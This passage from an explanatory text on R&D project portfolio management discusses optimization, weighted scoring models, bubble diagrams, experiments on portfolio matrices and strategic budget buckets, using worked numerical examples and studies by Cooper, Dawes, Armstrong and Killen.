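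Managers may also avoid optimization because they want to keep their discretion. If a model picks the portfolio, they have less power to support a favourite project, reward a colleague or strike a bargain in a meeting. In Souder's second study, managers often rejected a model that could have improved on their portfolios, which fits this explanation. The rejection of black-box models in the interviews from the 1990s fits it too.

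Managers can also have good reasons to keep the final say, because they may know things that are not in the model. Some of the Northwestern evidence counts against the idea that they mainly protect their own interests. At the capital goods firm, two projects ended because the people who had proposed them recommended dropping them after seeing the analysis. *Factors Affecting Adoption of a Quantitative Method for R&D Project Selection*, which seems to report the same experiment, found that people's willingness to adopt the technique depended heavily on how valuable they thought its data were. Changes in the organization's processes mattered less than many management theorists would have expected.

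At another manufacturer, the Northwestern team tested possible reasons why final decisions differed from the results of economic analysis. The differences depended on how people saw a project's long-term contribution, priority and urgency. Senior managers' apparent interest in a project and the amount already spent on it did not help explain them. The study covered only one firm and relied on perceptions, which may not reveal much about politics, but it suggests that managers departed from the analysis mostly because they had other goals in mind.

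### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A firm that has kept its old forecasts could run a modern version of Souder's test to show how much poor inputs matter. It would give the forecasts to an optimizer and compare the resulting portfolio with the one its managers chose, using what the projects later earned. The hardest part would be estimating what unfunded projects would have earned. Poor inputs or missing knowledge would be enough to explain why managers avoid the optimizer if its portfolio did worse than theirs, but not if it did better and they still refused to use it.

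Researchers could also compare portfolios within the same firm. Forecasts for cost improvements are much more accurate than forecasts for products new to the world, so if inputs are the main obstacle, firms should be more willing to use optimization for cost improvements. Another option is to study firms that have used portfolio management software for years. Demel points out that such software already collects much of the data an optimizer needs, so if these firms still do not optimize, a lack of data is probably not what stops them.

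Researchers could test whether managers reject computed portfolios because the model omits some of their goals. They could let managers object to the portfolio and add a constraint for each objection. If the objections ran out after a few rounds and the managers accepted a portfolio that differed from their original choice, missing goals were the problem. If the managers kept objecting until the model produced their original choice, they were probably defending a decision they had already made, although they could have had good reasons that they found hard to put into words.

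Timing should be less of an obstacle for firms that decide on all their projects once a year, so they should optimize more often than firms that decide at gates throughout the year. An experiment would be the best way to test whether managers avoid optimization to keep their discretion. A large company could give all its business units the same model, but show the recommended portfolio to only the unit head in half of them and to the whole leadership team in the other half. The data, goals and timing would be the same on average in both groups. If unit heads were much less willing to run the model when their colleagues could see the result, the most likely reason would be that they wanted to keep their discretion.

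## Scoring models

Managers can use a scoring model to compare projects on more than their forecast earnings. They rate each project on several criteria, multiply the ratings by weights and add up the results. Cooper and colleagues found that many firms claimed to have such a model but often stopped using it, because the criteria were badly chosen or the model was awkward to use in meetings. They thought the one at the chemical company Hoechst was among the best they had seen. Hoechst had refined it over several years, and it groups 19 criteria into five factors:

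| Factor | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reward | Five-year cash flow; payback time; time to commercial start-up |
| Fit with business strategy | Match with the strategy; impact on the business |
| Strategic leverage | Proprietary position; platform for growth; product's life in the market; synergy with other operations |
| Probability of commercial success | Market need; market maturity; competition; commercial skills; reliability of the commercial assumptions; regulatory, social and political impact |
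| Probability of technical success | Size of the technical gap; complexity; technical skills; available people and facilities |

Managers rate a project from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Written descriptions, called anchors, define ratings of 1, 4, 7 and 10, so managers mean roughly the same thing by the same number. For example, on the availability of people and facilities, a project gets a 1 if the firm would have to hire or build them and a 10 if they are available immediately.

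Hoechst adds up the ratings within each factor and then adds the five factors together using weights. The weights have to allow for the number of criteria in each factor. Otherwise the probability of commercial success, with six criteria, would count three times as much as fit with strategy, which has two. Here is how the calculation might look for two projects at the coatings unit, using invented weights and each factor's average rating:

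| Factor | Weight | Self-cleaning coating | Cheaper pigment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 25% | 8 | 5 |
| Fit with business strategy | 20% | 9 | 5 |
| Strategic leverage | 20% | 8 | 3 |
| Probability of commercial success | 20% | 5 | 8 |
| Probability of technical success | 15% | 3 | 9 |
| Score, out of a maximum of 10 | | 6.85 | 5.80 |

At Hoechst's gates, the cut-off was 50% of the maximum score, though managers also considered other information. Both projects would pass. Even a project halfway up every scale would exceed the cut-off, scoring 55%, because the lowest possible rating is 1. Immediately after the gate meeting, managers compared the new project's score with those of active projects to decide its priority.

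The Value Based Scorecard, which Cooper and Sommer designed for major projects from the development gate onwards, has only five factors. Managers rate a project's fit with the firm's mission and strategy, its appeal to customers, its use of the firm's existing strengths, its technical feasibility, and its reward compared with its risk. The factors have roughly equal weights because managers find it hard to agree on unequal ones, and a firm would need to study its past projects to calculate them. Some factors also have a minimum rating, and managers should stop a project that falls below it.

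Equal weights make sense only if a 5 on one scale is about as good as a 5 on another. *Scoring methods for evaluating and selecting early stage technology and innovation projects* (Mitchell, Phaal and Athanassopoulou, 2018) suggests writing the description for the middle of each scale first. A manager who knew only that a project fit this description should be undecided about it. The team then writes the other descriptions so that equal ratings are equally attractive. This replaces explicit weights, but the team still has to judge how important each criterion is when it writes the descriptions.

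### When to add and when to multiply

Adding ratings lets a project's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Cooper and Edgett consider it inconceivable that a project that doesn't fit the strategy could get onto the active list under Hoechst's model, because six of the 19 criteria concern strategy. But if the five factors have equal weights, a project that averages 1 on both strategic factors and 8 on the other three scores 52% and passes the cut-off. A firm that wants to exclude such projects needs a minimum rating for strategy.

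Compensation causes more trouble when the criteria are value and chance of success. Suppose managers rate both from 1 to 10. Project A gets 10 for value and 1 for chance of success, and project B gets 5 for each. An equally weighted average puts A ahead by 5.5 to 5.0, but multiplying the ratings puts B ahead by 25 to 10.

Multiplying the ratings for value and chance of success is right if they are proportional to what they measure, since a valuable product earns nothing if it doesn't work. A 10 for value must mean twice as much money as a 5, and ratings of 1 and 5 for chance of success must mean 10% and 50%. Project B, rated 5 on both, then has two and a half times the expected value of project A, rated 10 for value and 1 for chance of success. Adding is right for separate benefits, such as extra sales and lower factory costs, because the firm keeps one even if it loses the other.

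The result of multiplying also depends on the anchors. Suppose a rating of 1 means a 40% chance of success and a 10 means 90%, with even steps between them. B's rating of 5 then means about 62%. A's expected value is 10 × 0.40 = 4.0 and B's is 5 × 0.62 = 3.1, so A is better even though B's ratings have the higher product. A firm that has estimated probabilities should multiply by those, not by ratings.

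Mitchell and colleagues combine the two rules by having managers average a project's opportunity ratings and its feasibility ratings separately, then multiply the two averages. They describe the product as a rough guide to return on investment, reasoning that opportunity reflects a project's value and feasibility reflects the investment it requires. Multiplying prevents high feasibility from making up for a poor opportunity. But in their sample scale for sales, a rating of 4 means a gross margin of £3 million and an 8 means £15 million. Multiplying the ratings therefore treats the larger opportunity as twice as good, although its gross margin is five times as large.

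Another problem is that overlapping criteria count the same thing twice. If managers give equal weight to net present value, market profitability and technical feasibility, profit accounts for two-thirds of the score. In the Value Based Scorecard, an unfamiliar technology can lower the ratings for both existing strengths and technical feasibility. Clay Products ranked its six projects by combining the productivity index with a score from a very similar scorecard. The scorecard's reward factor already includes the productivity index, so the index counted twice.

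Ratings can also overlap because of a halo effect, when a good impression of a project raises its ratings on every criterion. Managers at the Royal Bank of Canada told Cooper and colleagues that projects rated high on one criterion tended to rate high on many others, and the bank cut its list to five criteria. That was sensible whether the cause was a halo effect or criteria that measured the same thing, since the extra ratings added little information.

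### Why crude weights can work

The choice of criteria in a scoring model often matters more than the weights. The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges with two kinds of weighted sum in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. An improper one uses weights chosen some other way, such as equal or random weights.

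One of the improper models predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. It was right for 40 of 42 couples. Harford (2026) warns in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that researchers should ask couples about their happiness before the counting starts, because the count could change their answers. A firm testing a scoring model has a similar problem if the managers who scored a project later decide whether it succeeded.

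The other studies give a fuller comparison in the figures below, which are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. Dawes gave each random weight the correct sign and tested the fitted weights on cases not used to calculate them.

| Outcome | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
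| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, with Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. They also beat fitted weights except on the diagnoses, which had by far the most data, with 861 patients and 11 test scores. The Illinois study had only 90 students and 10 variables. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they do better than equal ones. A firm with Hoechst's 19 criteria would therefore need results from 285 to 380 finished projects. Few business units have that many, so Cooper and Sommer's choice of roughly equal weights is reasonable.

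The result holds only if people pick criteria that predict the outcome and know which direction is good for each. A higher rating must also be better whatever the other ratings are, and the criteria must be on comparable scales. Getting a direction wrong is worse than getting a weight wrong. A scoring tool that Mitchell and colleagues adapted from one at DuPont, another chemical company, gives 10 points for high technical uncertainty and 1 for low. This is probably a mistake, but a firm that copied it would give projects extra points for technical uncertainty.

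The criteria also should not be negatively correlated, but in R&D projects they often are. Suppose one manager gives criterion X twice the weight of Y, and another does the reverse. If X and Y are unrelated, the two managers' scores have a correlation of 0.80, so they mostly agree. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.50, and if X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, it falls to zero.

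Ambitious projects tend to offer large rewards but have low chances of success, and weights matter when criteria are negatively correlated in this way. In the coatings example, moving 15 percentage points of weight from reward to technical success puts the pigment ahead of the self-cleaning coating, by 6.4 to 6.1. The managers would have to agree on how much risk to take, and equal weights would only hide their disagreement.

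Whether a model adds or multiplies ratings matters most for projects that rate high on one criterion and low on another. Across all 100 pairs of ratings from 1 to 10, the sum and the product have a correlation of 0.94. But a project rated 10 and 1 has the same sum as one rated 6 and 5, while their products are 10 and 30.

Most of Dawes's evidence is also about people, and many of the inputs were grades and test scores. Ratings of R&D projects are opinions, which may be less reliable. The closest parallel Dawes describes is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors rated several features of each patient's biopsy and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a formula with fitted weights did predict survival from their ratings of the features. The doctors had picked up useful information but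 combined it badly. Managers may do the same, but a firm can find out only by comparing their ratings with results.

### Tests against economic models

*Computational Analysis of Scoring Models for R and D Project Selection* (Moore and Baker, 1969) was one of two studies that year that compared scoring models directly with economic ones. It compared the rankings from scoring models with those from a profitability index and a linear programming model, a form of mathematical optimization. A scoring model's performance depended heavily on details that its builders had often chosen arbitrarily, such as the number and width of the rating categories.

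The DuPont tool gives 1 point for a net present value below $10 million, 3 points for $10–50 million and 10 points for anything higher. A project worth $11 million gets the same 3 points as one worth $49 million, while one worth $51 million gets 10. An ordinary forecasting error could therefore move a project into a different category and change its rank.

Moore and Baker also found that adding ratings had important advantages over multiplying them. Many authors had recommended multiplying because it spreads the scores out more. This is a poor reason, because the arithmetic can produce a wide spread even when the projects differ little. That objection does not apply to multiplying a project's value by its chance of success.

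*An analytical approach to scoring model design* (Moore and Baker, 1969) proposed a scoring model based on the statistical pattern of the projects a firm receives. Moore and Baker found that it compared favourably with more widely accepted models in accuracy and in sensitivity to estimation errors. Together, the two papers suggest that a scoring model can come close to an economic one if its builders design and check it carefully.

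But matching an economic model's ranking is of limited use, because a firm with good financial estimates could use the economic model itself, and one with poor estimates needs to know which method picks products that later earn more. Mitchell, Phaal and colleagues (2022), in *How to Build a Customized Scoring Tool*, recommend scoring for early projects and think it may no longer be appropriate once there is enough information for a business plan. Cooper and Sommer also use scores later, with financial value as one factor.

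Cooper and Sommer report that research-based scorecards have predicted the outcomes of new products before development with up to 83% accuracy. This is encouraging, but it is the best result, not a typical one. The figure also depends on the mix of projects. If 60% of products succeed, for example, predicting success every time would be 60% accurate. Cooper and Sommer cite research supporting each factor in the Value Based Scorecard, but do not compare its total scores with what products later earned. The survey finding that scoring models pick high-value projects rests on managers' opinions.

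### Scores that bunch in the middle

Scoring models often give most projects similar scores. Cooper and Edgett complain that every project seems to get 60 out of 100. A model like that would stop very few projects at Hoechst's cut-off of 50.

Averaging causes much of the bunching in scores. If ratings from 1 to 10 were random and independent, 95% of projects would score between 42 and 68 out of 100 with 19 criteria, and between roughly 30 and 80 with five. Extreme anchors make the bunching worse. Mitchell and colleagues point out that "Sales over 100 million" is a bad description for the top of a scale if a firm can realistically expect 20 million at most, because no project will ever get the highest rating.

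Clay Products gave six projects scores from 65.1 to 82.5 and funded the top four, although only 5.9 points separated fourth place from fifth. In Cooper's test of AI-PRISM, managers' scores for the same project had an average standard deviation of 17.5%, so the average of six managers' scores could easily be off by 7%. An executive at Hoechst compared such precision to measuring a soft banana with a micrometer.

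Bunching also makes it risky to divide scores by cost. Cooper and colleagues suggest doing this because large projects rose to the top of one firm's list, while smaller ones might have offered more for the money. *A practical R&D project-selection scoring tool* (Henriksen and Traynor, 1999) also treats value as depending on both merit and cost, in a tool for a federal research laboratory. The aim is sensible, but division works only if the score is proportional to value. At Clay Products the highest score was about a quarter above the lowest, while costs differed by a factor of ten. Dividing by cost would have ranked Adsorbant-100 first because it was the cheapest project, although it had the lowest score and was worth only $150,000.

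Cooper and Edgett recommend forced ranking as the remedy. Managers rank the projects on each criterion and combine the ranks, as the telecommunications supplier did with its three measures. Kodak ranked projects on five criteria at its portfolio reviews: strategic fit, product advantage, probability of technical success, market attractiveness and value to the company. Cooper and Edgett suggest setting aside the projects that the firm must do and those it clearly won't, then ranking the rest.

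Ranking produces a clear order but adds no information about the projects. Even two nearly identical projects get different ranks. The order can also depend on which other projects are on the list. Suppose the ship coating ranks 1, 1 and 2 on three criteria and the wind-turbine coating ranks 2, 2 and 1, so the ship coating comes first. Then two weak projects join the list, ranking last on the first two criteria but between the coatings on the third. The ship coating's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while the turbine coating's stay the same. The turbine coating now leads, even though the assessments of both coatings are unchanged.

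Forced ranking also cannot show whether the top project is worth funding, because a project can rank first on a list of bad ones. It is more useful at a portfolio review, where managers compare projects, than at a gate with a fixed cut-off. Fewer criteria and more realistic anchors would reduce the bunching without these side effects.

### Accuracy, consistency and discussion

People who use the Value Based Scorecard told Cooper and Sommer that its main benefit was the discussion rather than the score. Each manager first rates the project alone, then sees everyone's ratings on a large screen. The managers with the highest and lowest ratings have to defend them. In Cooper and Sommer's example, only the R&D director rated the project poorly, mainly because of doubts about its technical feasibility and appeal to customers. If the director knew of a technical flaw that the others had missed,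 that rating would matter more than all the others, and averaging the ratings would have hidden it.

Grundfos, a Danish pump maker, also valued the structure that scoring gave its meetings. Mitchell and colleagues report that scoring took about half an hour per project, and that the company thought it was making better decisions at its quarterly portfolio meetings. One co-author worked at Grundfos and helped introduce the method there. The company had not compared the financial results of projects chosen with and without scoring, and had no plans to, so its experience is evidence that managers found scoring useful, but not that it helped them choose better projects.

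Consistency is a separate benefit, and it can improve accuracy. Dawes describes how researchers worked out the weights that each Illinois judge seemed to use and put them into a formula. Every formula predicted students' grades better than the judge it imitated. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, whereas a person's judgement varies. But formulas with random weights did about as well as those with the judges' weights, so the judges' weights did not explain the improvement.

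This evidence conflicts with the usual practice of treating the score as a starting point and letting managers make the final choice. Managers who have no information beyond the ratings will probably choose worse if they override the score. If they do have more information, they can correct a rating or add a criterion that applies to every project. It is therefore most useful to discuss the individual ratings. A manager who thinks the self-cleaning coating deserves less than 6.85 should have to explain which rating is wrong.

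## Bubble diagrams

A scoring model combines a project's reward and its chance of success into one total, so a risky project with a large reward can get the same score as a safe one with a small reward. A bubble diagram shows reward and chance of success separately, with each project drawn as a circle. Managers usually use these diagrams to see whether the portfolio is balanced, and in the surveys, firms that used them reported better balance.

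The most popular version plots risk against reward. In Cooper and Edgett's example, the vertical axis is the probability of technical success and the horizontal axis is net present value. Net present value already allows for the chance that customers will not buy, so the vertical axis covers only technical risk. A firm that plotted expected commercial value instead would count technical risk twice. Other firms rate the reward in words, from "modest" to "excellent", because they think too much financial analysis can harm a project in its early stages. The area of each circle shows what the firm spends on the project in a year, in money or staff time.

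The reward axis runs backwards, with the highest values on the left, so the best projects are at the top left.

| Quadrant | Position | Chance of success | Reward | Typical projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearls | Top left | High | High | Potential star products |
| Oysters | Bottom left | Low | High | Long shots that need a technical breakthrough |
| Bread and butter | Top right | High | Low | Fixes, extensions and updates |
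| White elephants | Bottom right | Low | Low | Weak projects that are hard to stop |

In the scoring example, the self-cleaning coating was rated 8 for reward and 3 for technical success, so it would be an oyster. The cheaper pigment, rated 5 and 9, would be bread and butter.

### A chemical company's projects

Cooper and Edgett's example comes from a unit of a major chemical company that wanted to grow fast. It had two pearls, one of them well funded, and three oysters that received little money. More than half of the spending went to bread-and-butter projects and about a quarter to white elephants, which made up a third of the projects. That left less than a quarter for the five high-reward projects. The unit also favoured the short term. Cooper and colleagues report that about 65% of its money was going to eight projects due for launch within two years.

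Cooper and Edgett conclude that the unit had too many white elephants and too few pearls, spent too much on bread and butter, and badly underfunded its oysters. The case against the white elephants is the clearest, since they were weak on both axes. Spending half the budget on bread and butter could be reasonable for a unit whose strategy is to defend a mature product.

Whether a project is classed as bread and butter or as a pearl also depends on how the firm divides its work into projects. The largest bread-and-butter circle was a cluster of related renewal projects. If five renewals are worth $2 million each, on an axis that runs to $10 million, each one is bread and butter. Combined into one programme worth $10 million, the same work would be a pearl.

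A diagram like this can lead managers to cut projects. One manager told Cooper and colleagues that his or her firm's first risk-reward diagram showed half of its projects, including some of the big ones, in the wrong quadrants. By the end of the year the firm had cut its project list in half. A ranked list might have exposed the same projects, and the manager did not report whether the remaining ones earned more. But many firms have far too many projects, so even a crude chart is useful if it persuades managers to stop the weakest ones.

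### Circle area and the budget

When area represents spending and the budget is fixed, the total area of the circles is constant. A manager who wants to add a project therefore has to remove or shrink other circles. Cooper and Edgett consider this the elegance of the diagram, because managers have to face the fact that other projects "must pay the price".

Allowing circles to shrink weakens this discipline. Suppose the coatings unit spends $8 million a year on eight equal projects and wants to add a ninth that costs $1 million. It could cut each existing project's budget by an eighth. Each circle would lose an eighth of its area but become only about 6% narrower, so the chart would look almost the same even though every existing project would slow down.

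A bubble diagram can completely hide a staff shortage if the area of each circle shows the number of people assigned to a project. At Acme, the areas would have added up to the number of people available, although the projects needed more than twice as many, and an understaffed project would have looked like a small one. Acme could have shown the shortage by drawing an outer ring around each circle to represent the staff the project needed.

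### 3M's ellipses

A circle's position depends on a single estimate of reward and a single estimate of the chance of success. If the reward estimate is off by a factor of two, a project plotted at $4 million may belong at $8 million, on the other side of the chart.

Some businesses at 3M, the American manufacturer, show this uncertainty in their bubble diagrams. They make optimistic and pessimistic estimates of each project's net present value, and low, likely and high estimates of its chance of technical success. They draw each project as an ellipse that covers both ranges. A small circle means the firm is fairly sure of both estimates, while a wide, flat ellipse means it is fairly sure of the chance of technical success but not of the net present value.

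The drawback is that an ellipse's size no longer represents spending, so the total area is not fixed. Someone used to the chemical company's chart could also mistake a large ellipse for a large budget.

In 1997, Procter & Gamble was still experimenting with a three-dimensional chart that placed spheres by net present value, time to launch and probability of commercial success. A bar through each sphere showed the range of net present values, which the company calculated by Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, a computer draws thousands of random combinations of sales, costs and launch dates from the estimated range of each.

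### What the diagram leaves out

A bubble diagram does not rank projects, and its quadrants are a poor substitute for a ranking. For example, a white elephant might be worth $2 million if it worked, with a 30% chance of working and $100,000 still to spend. Its expected value after that cost is $500,000, or $5 for each dollar still to spend. A pearl worth $10 million if it worked, with an 80% chance of working and $4 million still to spend, has an expected value of $4 million after that cost, or $1 for each dollar. A firm short of money should finish the white elephant first. The circles do not show this because their area represents annual spending, not the cost of finishing.

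Bubble diagrams also don't show managers what the right balance is. A portfolio manager at Hewlett-Packard told Cooper and colleagues that it would help to have rules of thumb for balance, like those stock market investors use. The telecommunications supplier that averaged its projects' ranks then used maps to check the balance, but it was unclear whether managers would cancel anything if the balance was wrong. Reckitt & Colman and the Royal Bank of Canada tried maps at gate meetings but soon gave them up. At Reckitt & Colman, the maps had only added to the confusion. These problems help explain why few businesses relied mainly on bubble diagrams.

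The diagram also does not show whether projects would fail together. Suppose the coatings for ships and wind turbines use the same new resin. One could be a pearl and the other an oyster, far apart on the chart, yet both would fail if the resin did. The chemical company shaded its circles by product line, which helps a little because products in one line often share customers, but the shading would not show that both coatings depend on the resin. Covariances would measure the shared risk, if the firm could estimate them.

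### An experiment with a portfolio matrix

Some people dismiss bubble diagrams as a copy of the Boston Consulting Group's growth-share matrix from the 1970s. That matrix classifies a company's existing businesses by the growth of their market and by their market share relative to the leading competitor. A "star" has high growth and a high share, a "cash cow" has low growth and a high share, a "wildcat" has high growth and a low share, and a "dog" is low on both. The usual advice is to invest in stars, take money out of cash cows and spend nothing on dogs.

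Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making*, tested whether the matrix misleads people. The experiments took place between 1985 and 1990 and involved 1,015 business students and middle managers attending courses, mostly in New Zealand and the United States. Participants played a manager who could fund only one of two projects, in a company that wanted to maximize its profits.

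One project was an advertising campaign for Sunbars, a "star" product. It cost $1.8 million and would bring in $1.5 million over ten years, so it would lose money even before discounting. The other was a cheaper method of making Digits, a "dog" product. It cost $1.5 million and would save $500,000 a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 12%, the campaign has a net present value of about −$0.8 million and the cheaper method about $1.3 million.

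Some participants received a textbook description of the matrix, some an explanation of net present value and some no method at all.

| Method described | Participants | Chose the losing project |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-share matrix | 296 | 63.5% |
| None | 228 | 44.7% |
| Net present value | 232 | 37.1% |

Nearly half of the people without a method chose badly. Giving people a description of the matrix raised that share by 19 percentage points, far more than chance would explain.

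Of the people who used the matrix in their reasoning, 87% picked the losing project, compared with 15% of those who calculated profits. This comparison exaggerates the harm, because participants chose their own method, and those who could calculate a profit would probably have chosen well anyway. The random assignment allows a fairer estimate. The description raised the share of people using the matrix from 9% to 58%. If it affected only the people it persuaded to use the matrix, it moved about 38% of them from the better project to the worse one.

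Armstrong and Brodie also considered whether people used the matrix only because the experimenters had given it to them. They gave 40 middle managers both the matrix and a method based on profits, and 60% still chose the losing project. The group is small, but the result suggests that adding a financial calculation may not be enough to keep the matrix from misleading managers.

Armstrong and Brodie's experiment could show harm from the matrix but not benefit, because they deliberately made the good project a "dog". They could not devise a case in which the matrix would improve the decision. Replying to a critic in *Portfolio Planning Methods*, Brodie (1994) agreed that the study was flawed and that managers probably misuse such methods. *Making tough decisions competently* (2016) also criticizes the earlier designs, but its own experiment with 150 people again linked portfolio planning methods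 to poor decisions.

### How far the matrix resembles a project diagram

Cooper and Edgett reject the comparison between bubble diagrams and the matrix. The matrix plots existing businesses whose performance is known, while a bubble diagram plots projects that may become businesses and usually has different axes. Plotting projects is hardly an advantage, since their positions are less certain than those of existing businesses.

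The difference in axes matters more, because net present value estimates what the next dollar will earn, which market growth and market share do not measure. On a risk-reward diagram, the Digits invention would have been a pearl, because its value was high and the participants knew that the forecasts were reliable. The Sunbars campaign would have been at the low end of the reward axis. The diagram would have shown the right project as the better one, so the experiment is weak evidence against diagrams with a financial axis.

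It is a better warning about axes built from broad ratings. Specialty Minerals, a Pfizer spin-off, measures "value to the company" by adding ratings for financial attractiveness and competitive advantage. A strong competitive position can therefore make up for a poor return, much as it did for Sunbars.

Armstrong and Brodie suspect that the labels are part of the problem, because people who have called a product a "dog" may stop looking at the numbers. If they are right, calling a project a "white elephant" could lead a firm to cancel it even when it needs only another $100,000.

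### Showing the links between projects

Bubble diagrams show projects as separate circles, and one remedy is to draw the links between them. Killen, who also worked on the Australian survey, tested a network map in which an arrow between two circles shows that one project needs something from the other. A circle's area shows the investment and its colour shows the project's strategic importance, but its position has no meaning.

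Killen's *Managing portfolio interdependencies* describes an experiment in which 480 master's students had 15 minutes to cut a budget by 10% by cancelling one or more of 26 projects. They had to give equal weight to the links between projects, strategic fit and return on investment. All received the same data, but each saw the links as a network map, a grid or a column in a table. Of the students with the map, 33% made the best choice, compared with 16% of those with the grid and 17% of those with the table. Among students who missed the best choice, those with the map still made better choices than the others.

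Killen (2013), in *Evaluation of project interdependency visualizations through decision scenario experimentation*, had reported results of 35% with the map, 27% with the grid and 17% with the table for 104 students from 2011. The larger sample ran from 2011 to 2015 and seems to include these students, so the two reports are not independent. Without the 2011 students, the larger sample's figures would be about 33% for the map, 13% for the grid and 17% for the table. The map's advantage therefore held up in later classes, but the apparent benefit of the grid disappeared.

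Killen (2022) adds in *Visualising data for project portfolio decision making* that the map made decisions quicker. The experiment does not show this, since everyone had the same 15 minutes and the groups did not differ significantly in whether they felt that was enough. Killen also warns that if a chart's format can change decisions, a badly designed or slanted chart can bias them.

No group in these experiments used a bubble diagram, and the task involved many links between projects, which favoured the display that showed those links most clearly. Evidence from firms is less direct. *The Role of Decision Makers' Use of Visualizations* (Killen, Geraldi and Kock, 2020) reports a survey of 138 firms in which those whose decision makers used more visual displays had more successful portfolios, but this may be because better-run firms use more visual displays.

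A network map would also miss some shared risks. It would have an arrow from the resin project to the ship coating, but none between two house paints that depend on the same customers. And two-thirds of the students with the map still did not find the best choice. If the firm can write its three criteria as a formula, an optimizer could find the best choice.

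## Strategic budget buckets

Managers can see from a bubble diagram that most of their money goes to small improvements, but they still have to decide how much should go to other work and then move the money. With strategic buckets, they first set the share of the budget for each type of project, then choose projects within that share.

Cooper and colleagues describe a composite procedure, because each firm they interviewed used only parts of it. Senior managers start from the unit's strategy and choose how to divide the money. Common dimensions are strategic goals (such as defending the existing business or diversifying), product lines, types of project, regions, and how familiar the firm is with the technology and the market. A unit of Exxon Chemicals divided its budget among six types of project, according to how new the product and the market were. Rohde & Schwarz, a German electronics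 company, used a scoring model to divide money among its product lines.

The managers then set target shares of spending. Four product lines, five project types and three regions make 60 combinations, more than the number of projects in most units, so managers merge them into a few buckets, such as cost reductions for all products. Next they sort the existing projects into the buckets, add up current spending in each and compare it with the target to find the gaps. Finally, they rank the projects within each bucket, using a financial measure or a scoring model. To close the gaps, they can stop some projects at once or make approval easier or harder for future projects of a given type.

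Cooper and colleagues give an example with four buckets and 27 projects. The table totals the project costs in millions of dollars, assuming that managers fund projects in rank order until the next one would exceed the bucket's budget.

| Bucket | Target spending | Cost of all candidates | Projects funded | Cost of funded projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New products, line A | 8.7 | 20.1 | 4 of 8 | 8.4 |
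| New products, line B | 18.5 | 12.7 | 4 of 4 | 12.7 |
| Maintenance, lines A and B | 10.8 | 15.1 | 6 of 8 | 10.5 |
| Cost reductions, all products | 7.8 | 9.6 | 5 of 7 | 7.4 |

The unit has $45.8 million to spend and $57.5 million in candidate projects, but it would leave $6.8 million unspent if it kept strictly to the buckets. Of that, $5.8 million is in line B, which has too few projects, while four projects in line A are unfunded. If the strategy depends on growth in line B, the gap shows that the unit needs more ideas there. In the meantime, the unspent money could fund the next two projects in line A. Managers might lend it to line A for a year, but they would find it hard to recover if a project lasted three years.

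A unit that finds all this too elaborate can use fewer buckets. Cooper and Edgett describe a method at Honeywell-AlliedSignal, an American industrial company, which takes its name from the three-pointed Mercedes-Benz star. The leadership team divides the R&D budget among three buckets:

- fundamental research and platform projects, which could lead to breakthroughs or to technologies that many later products can use
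- new products
- maintenance, which includes technical support and product improvements.

The team ranks projects separately in each bucket, so it is in effect running three portfolios. It can use different criteria for each one, such as net present value for process improvements and a scoring model for research projects.

Cooper and colleagues think the main weakness of buckets is the burden on senior managers, because setting the shares is slow, hard work. Managers also have to choose the shares without considering particular projects, which makes the exercise somewhat hypothetical.

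### What a bucket costs and what it protects against

Suppose a unit has $20 million and six candidate projects that cost $5 million each. Four are maintenance projects with estimated values of $20 million, $15 million, $12 million and $9 million. The other two are platform projects with estimated values of $8 million and $6 million.

If all six projects compete for the same budget, the unit funds the four maintenance projects, which it estimates are worth $56 million together. If it reserves half the budget for each type, it funds the best two projects of each type, which it estimates are worth $49 million, or $7 million less.

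The estimates for platform projects may be too low, perhaps because they leave out later products that would use the same technology. If the platform projects are worth twice their estimates, the bucketed set is worth $63 million. The maintenance projects are still worth $56 million, so using buckets gains the unit $7 million. A bucket therefore lowers the portfolio's estimated value but protects the firm if its estimates are biased against one type of project.

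The size of each bucket also matters. The table shows the total value of the funded projects, in millions of dollars, for three ways of dividing the budget.

| True value of platform projects | No buckets | 25% for platforms | 50% for platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as estimated | 56 | 55 | 49 |
| 1.5 times the estimate | 56 | 59 | 56 |
| Twice the estimate | 56 | 63 | 63 |
| Three times the estimate | 56 | 71 | 77 |

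Reserving 25% pays for one platform project and costs only $1 million if the estimates are right. It does at least as well as the 50% bucket until the platform projects are worth more than twice their estimates, because funding the second platform project means dropping a maintenance project worth $12 million. Managers who suspect a bias but have little idea of its size would do better to start with a small bucket.

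If they do know the size of the bias, they don't need a bucket, because they can double the platform estimates and rank all six projects together. This would also produce a set worth $63 million, and it would let them fund an exceptionally good maintenance project instead of a poor platform project.

A bucket makes things worse if the estimates for platform projects are too high. If the projects are worth only half their estimates, the 50% bucket yields $42 million instead of $56 million. The evidence on whether the estimates are too high or too low is mixed. Cooper recommends buckets as one remedy for the shortage of breakthrough products, and a business case can hardly include products that nobody has thought of yet. But the early estimates at Philips were too high on average, and a platform project is likely to spend a long time in its early stages.

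### Ranking first and checking afterwards

One division of the Royal Bank of Canada reverses the order of the steps. In a planning exercise called StratPlan, it scores its 12 product groups, places them on a grid like those consultants use for whole businesses, and gives each group a mission. Separately, managers score all the proposed projects, rank them in a single list and draw a line where the budget runs out.

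The managers then add up the proposed spending for each product group, express it as a percentage of the group's revenue and compare it with the group's mission. If a group meant to maintain and defend its position would get a large share of the money, they remove some of its projects and rank the list again. Reaching a final list takes several rounds. Spending as a percentage of revenue is a fair way to compare established groups, but it makes a new group look extravagant because the group has few sales.

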